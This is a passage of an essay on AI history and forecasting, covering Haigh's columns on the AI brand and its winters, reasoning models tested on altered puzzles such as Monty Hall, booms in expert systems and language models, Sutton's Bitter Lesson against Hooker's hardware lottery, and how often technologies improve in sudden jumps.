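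The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), one of five columns he wrote for the magazine *Communications of the ACM* between 2023 and 2025. Haigh's history gives reasons to doubt that past "AI progress" was a single trend, which is how many forecasters treat it when they extrapolate from it.

### A name with changing contents

John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop. Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* (2023) treats the term as a brand that researchers at a few elite universities used to win money and prestige. At first it mostly meant programs that searched through possible moves or proof steps. Later it meant rules written down by experts, then statistics, and now it means neural networks. Haigh says on his *AI History Project* web page that there is very little technical continuity between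 these approaches.

Whether work counted as AI could depend on chance. In 1968 a team programming a robot published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, and its creators became well known in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related method, with no connection to AI. The category also shrank whenever a program succeeded, because once computers could do a task, such as playing chess or planning routes, people decided that it didn't require intelligence.

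Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp see more continuity. Their *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026) describes AI as a web of ideas that change, recombine and sometimes disappear from view. One of Haigh's own examples, from *Between the Booms* (2024), fits this description. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM gave up on encoding grammar and instead used a large collection of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. IBM didn't call this work AI, and the label changed several times over the following decades, but GPT-1 also learned by predicting the next piece of text. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 100,000 times as much text as IBM's legal collection.

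### The disputed winter

An "AI winter" is a period when funding and enthusiasm collapse. Histories usually describe two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s. Haigh argues that the first never happened. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, supposedly after the worst of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 23% a year over that period, compared with about 19% in the four years before. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books through the 1970s.

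Haigh thinks the story of an AI winter came from a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. The Pentagon's research agency had funded these laboratories generously, but in 1973 the US Congress barred it from paying for work without a direct military use.

In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), Ted Senator still accepts that the first AI winter happened, and dates it from a critical British government report of 1973. Membership figures can't settle whether it happened, because they measure interest, not funding. AI research needed the largest computers of the time, so cuts at a few rich laboratories could have slowed the most ambitious work while the field as a whole grew.

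Nobody disputes the second winter, and Drew McDermott of Yale described it in advance. At a 1984 conference, he set out a worst case for the next five years in which start-ups failed, governments and large companies lost interest, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He called this unlikely, but according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), by the end of the decade it was happening just as he had described. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

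### Neural networks under another name

Neural networks are as old as the name "artificial intelligence". In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built one with a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. By the 1980s AI textbooks had all but dropped the subject, and one leading textbook dismissed it in two sentences. Research continued in psychology and engineering departments, usually under the name "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". In 1996 commercial machines began using a neural network from Bell Labs to read the digits on bank cheques.

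AI and machine-learning researchers stayed apart for a long time. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested. A year later AlexNet, a neural network from Toronto, easily won the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Anyone who judged AI's prospects in 2010 only by the researchers who called their work AI would have overlooked the people behind this advance.

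These networks mostly recognised things. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh dates the move toward generating things to 2014, when researchers trained two networks against each other, one producing fake pictures and the other trying to detect them. The transformer followed in 2017 and made it practical to train large text generators. Haigh argues that companies then revived the name "artificial intelligence" because films and novels had made it far more familiar than "large language model".

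Haigh is a sceptic, but he grants that in the 2010s "the AI surprises were coming on the upside". The long record of disappointment before then came mostly from methods researchers have since abandoned, so it is weak evidence about current methods.

### Six altered puzzles

Haigh still doubted that ChatGPT could reason, and tested it on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a swap. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is right only one time in three.

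Haigh changed a word or two at a time to make six versions of the Monty Hall problem in which switching doesn't help, and ChatGPT advised switching in all of them. In one, the host reveals the car. In another, every door hides a goat. A third has cars behind both closed doors. In a fourth, the host offers a swap for the open door, which has a goat behind it, and in a fifth the contestant wants a goat. The last version has only two doors, and the host has opened the one with the goat, so the contestant is certain to win by doing nothing.

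The column appeared in February 2025, but Haigh seems to have run the test in 2024, probably before the first reasoning models. Reasoning models still had the problem. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Proving that they can never all become the same colour takes some thought. With 15 purple and 15 yellow, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models including OpenAI's o1 and o3 did well on the hard originals and much worse on the easy versions. Every model did better when Malek and colleagues retold the easy problem with a different subject, such as football fans, so the models could often do the reasoning but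 had repeated a remembered solution. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same pattern with 149 variations on 25 puzzles.

The results from 2026 are better but still uneven. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tests models on a Monty Hall problem in which the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep. The doors hide this sheep, an ordinary sheep and a car. The host can't tell the sheep apart, and opens a door with the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had a 50% chance of doing so. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the contestant's door, so the contestant should stay, but several models still answered "switch".

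The models that Avena and colleagues tested averaged 96% accuracy on textbook probability problems and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the counterintuitive problems. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on real riddles and 50.7% on questions that looked like riddles but had literal answers. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that reasoning models had clearly improved on such tests, though their scores still varied a lot between equally difficult versions of a problem. All of these tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

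Haigh uses the puzzles to place ChatGPT in a long line of demonstrations that looked more general than they were. SHRDLU, a program from 1971, answered complicated English questions about a table of toy blocks. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even with blocks. The later studies support Haigh's narrower point that a model may repeat a learned answer even when the question has changed.

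AI agents have settled open research questions, which counts against Haigh's suggestion that a system that writes one word at a time is unlikely to produce new ideas. A model can't reproduce a proof from its training data if nobody has written that proof. The comparison with SHRDLU is therefore less convincing now. Haigh's history of the AI brand, the AI winters and neural networks doesn't depend on the puzzles.

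### Two booms compared

Senator compares the language-model boom with the boom in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a specialist's job, such as diagnosing infections.

| | Expert systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote rules | Models learn from text on the internet |
| Form of knowledge | Rules that people can read | Huge numbers of parameters that people can hardly interpret |
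| Papers with the term in the title at AAAI, a leading AI conference | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 1 in 2022, 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI |
| Hardware | Special workstations, made in small numbers mainly for research laboratories | Special chips from some of the world's richest companies |
| Weaknesses | Unreliable outside their rules, unable to learn, expensive to maintain | Inaccurate knowledge, invented content |

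Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as with expert systems, in a slow return to realism, or in an "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator hopes for a return to realism, in which language models become one tool among many, and considers it the most likely outcome, but doesn't rule out an explosion.

The comparison is weakest on the cost of maintaining knowledge, which did the most to ruin expert systems. The most famous one, XCON, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year. By 1989, though, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Such systems were supposed to replace experts, but most customers couldn't afford to hire the new experts needed to maintain them.

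Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and start-ups around that time. Companies found databases much easier to adopt, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Language models are more like databases in this respect, because anyone who can type a request can use one.

Senator also cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, which looked like an early sign of disillusionment in 2025. But the rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue since then shows that many customers found the models worth paying for.

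Investors may still lose a great deal of money, but that wouldn't mean the technology had failed. Haigh gives the example of Cisco, an internet equipment maker that was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By early 2025 its sales were higher than they had been then, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

### Computation or luck

Historians also disagree about why neural networks won. The best-known explanation comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people know, but programs that relied on search or learning overtook those efforts as computing became cheaper.

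Suppose a team spends three years encoding expert knowledge and gains as much as it would from ten times the computing power. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, a rival with a plain method can match that gain by waiting about 6.6 years. Over a three-year project, the hand-built knowledge therefore looks better, and Sutton thinks this is why researchers keep choosing it.

That calculation doesn't prove the lesson, because the first team also gets the cheaper computing and should keep its lead. Sutton's case also depends on the claim that built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it worse at using extra computation. His examples and the later scaling laws for text support this claim, though he chose the examples himself. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the lesson but asks what range of problems it applies to.

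Language models also fit Sutton's argument imperfectly, because they are trained on enormous quantities of human knowledge. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Reinforcement learning on mathematics, where models find solutions nobody wrote down, fits that description better than pretraining does.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at the large matrix multiplications that networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers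 did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

The hardware lottery may still be affecting which designs succeed. Capsule networks, an alternative design for vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on AI chips, which manufacturers have optimised for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which produces text by a different method from most language models and might be better in the long run. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware design. Google designed its own AI chips to suit neural networks after they had proved useful.

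Sutton and Hooker agree that neural networks needed cheap computation, but disagree about what would have happened without graphics chips. Sutton's view implies that networks would have won later, while Hooker's allows that something else might have won instead. The cheque reader of 1996 slightly favours Sutton's view, because it worked years before researchers trained networks on graphics chips. Hooker's view is harder to test, because there are no results by which to judge an idea that lost for lack of hardware. In 2020 Hooker also doubted that larger networks would be a sustainable route to human-like intelligence, and compared building them to building a ladder to the moon. Networks have improved enormously since then, but this doesn't show that they were the only way to make such progress.

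### Whether text had to come first

Machines could recognise pictures before they could write. AlexNet was labelling photographs six years before GPT-1, and neural networks began transcribing speech on Android phones at about the same time as AlexNet. But a text model was the first to take on a wide range of tasks.

Sutton's argument implies no fixed order, because the same general methods work on any data. The order would then depend on which data a model learns the most from with a given amount of computation. A minute of speech takes roughly 200 tokens as a transcript, while a minute of video takes over 34,000 with LLaVA-1.5's encoder. Learning what people know therefore took much less computation from text than from video, but that advantage should matter less as computing gets cheaper.

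Hooker's argument makes the order look more accidental. Image networks process all parts of a picture at once, which suits graphics chips. Before 2017, the main language networks processed words one after another, which left much of the chip idle. The transformer can train on all the words of a passage at once, so it let language models make full use of the hardware. With different chips, general ability might have come from another design, or perhaps from video.

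Neither argument gives much reason to expect physical action to come early, because cheaper computing doesn't let a real robot practise any faster. That text came before robots looks like the hardest part of the sequence to reverse, while its arrival before general vision looks more like a result of cost and luck.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a different reason for the lag in robotics. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was much easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers than to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the senses and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent. People find seeing and walking easy because most of the work is unconscious.

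Moravec's paradox would have helped the researchers who predicted in 2016 that robots would fold laundry years before programs could write simple Python code. It is less accurate about perception, which Moravec grouped with movement. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in the early 2010s, long before they were good at mathematics. Perception probably advanced sooner than movement because the web has billions of pictures but little data about touch.

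The paradox may also partly reflect which tasks people notice. Nobody finds it paradoxical that sorting a list is easy for both people and computers, or that predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. If people remember only the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the rule will seem stronger than it is.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has also studied how often technologies improve suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) examined 38 trends, such as the speed of travel and the power of explosives, and measured each jump by how many years of progress it equalled at the earlier rate. If the record bridge span had been growing by 10 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 500 metres, the jump would equal about 50 years of progress.

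Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had a main span almost twice as long as the previous record. The first nuclear weapons produced roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

Famous moments in AI were smaller jumps by this measure. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none that large when AlexNet won at image recognition, though it had only two years of earlier results to compare with. These findings give some support to forecasters who simply extend trends.

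The count of ten events in 38 trends probably overstates how common large jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends where it suspected one. The count also depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons, for instance, brought no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. When a trend is already fast, a jump equal to only a few years of progress at the earlier rate can be a large change. With AI agents' time horizons doubling every seven months, a two-year jump would have multiplied them by almost 11.

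### Institutions and the pace of effects

A sudden gain in ability may change society slowly. Electric power is the standard example. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

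Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view of AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI does very well, and open-ended ones. Senator's history of expert systems similarly describes a program that could diagnose illnesses but didn't help doctors much, because diagnosis was only a small part of their work.

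AI companies may be an exception, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish it, without waiting for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, then slow institutions elsewhere may not hold back AI's abilities much. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

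Their argument is about AI's effects, so it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do a given task. But it fits the forecasting record, in which the expert panel predicted the wider economy more accurately than AI's benchmark scores.
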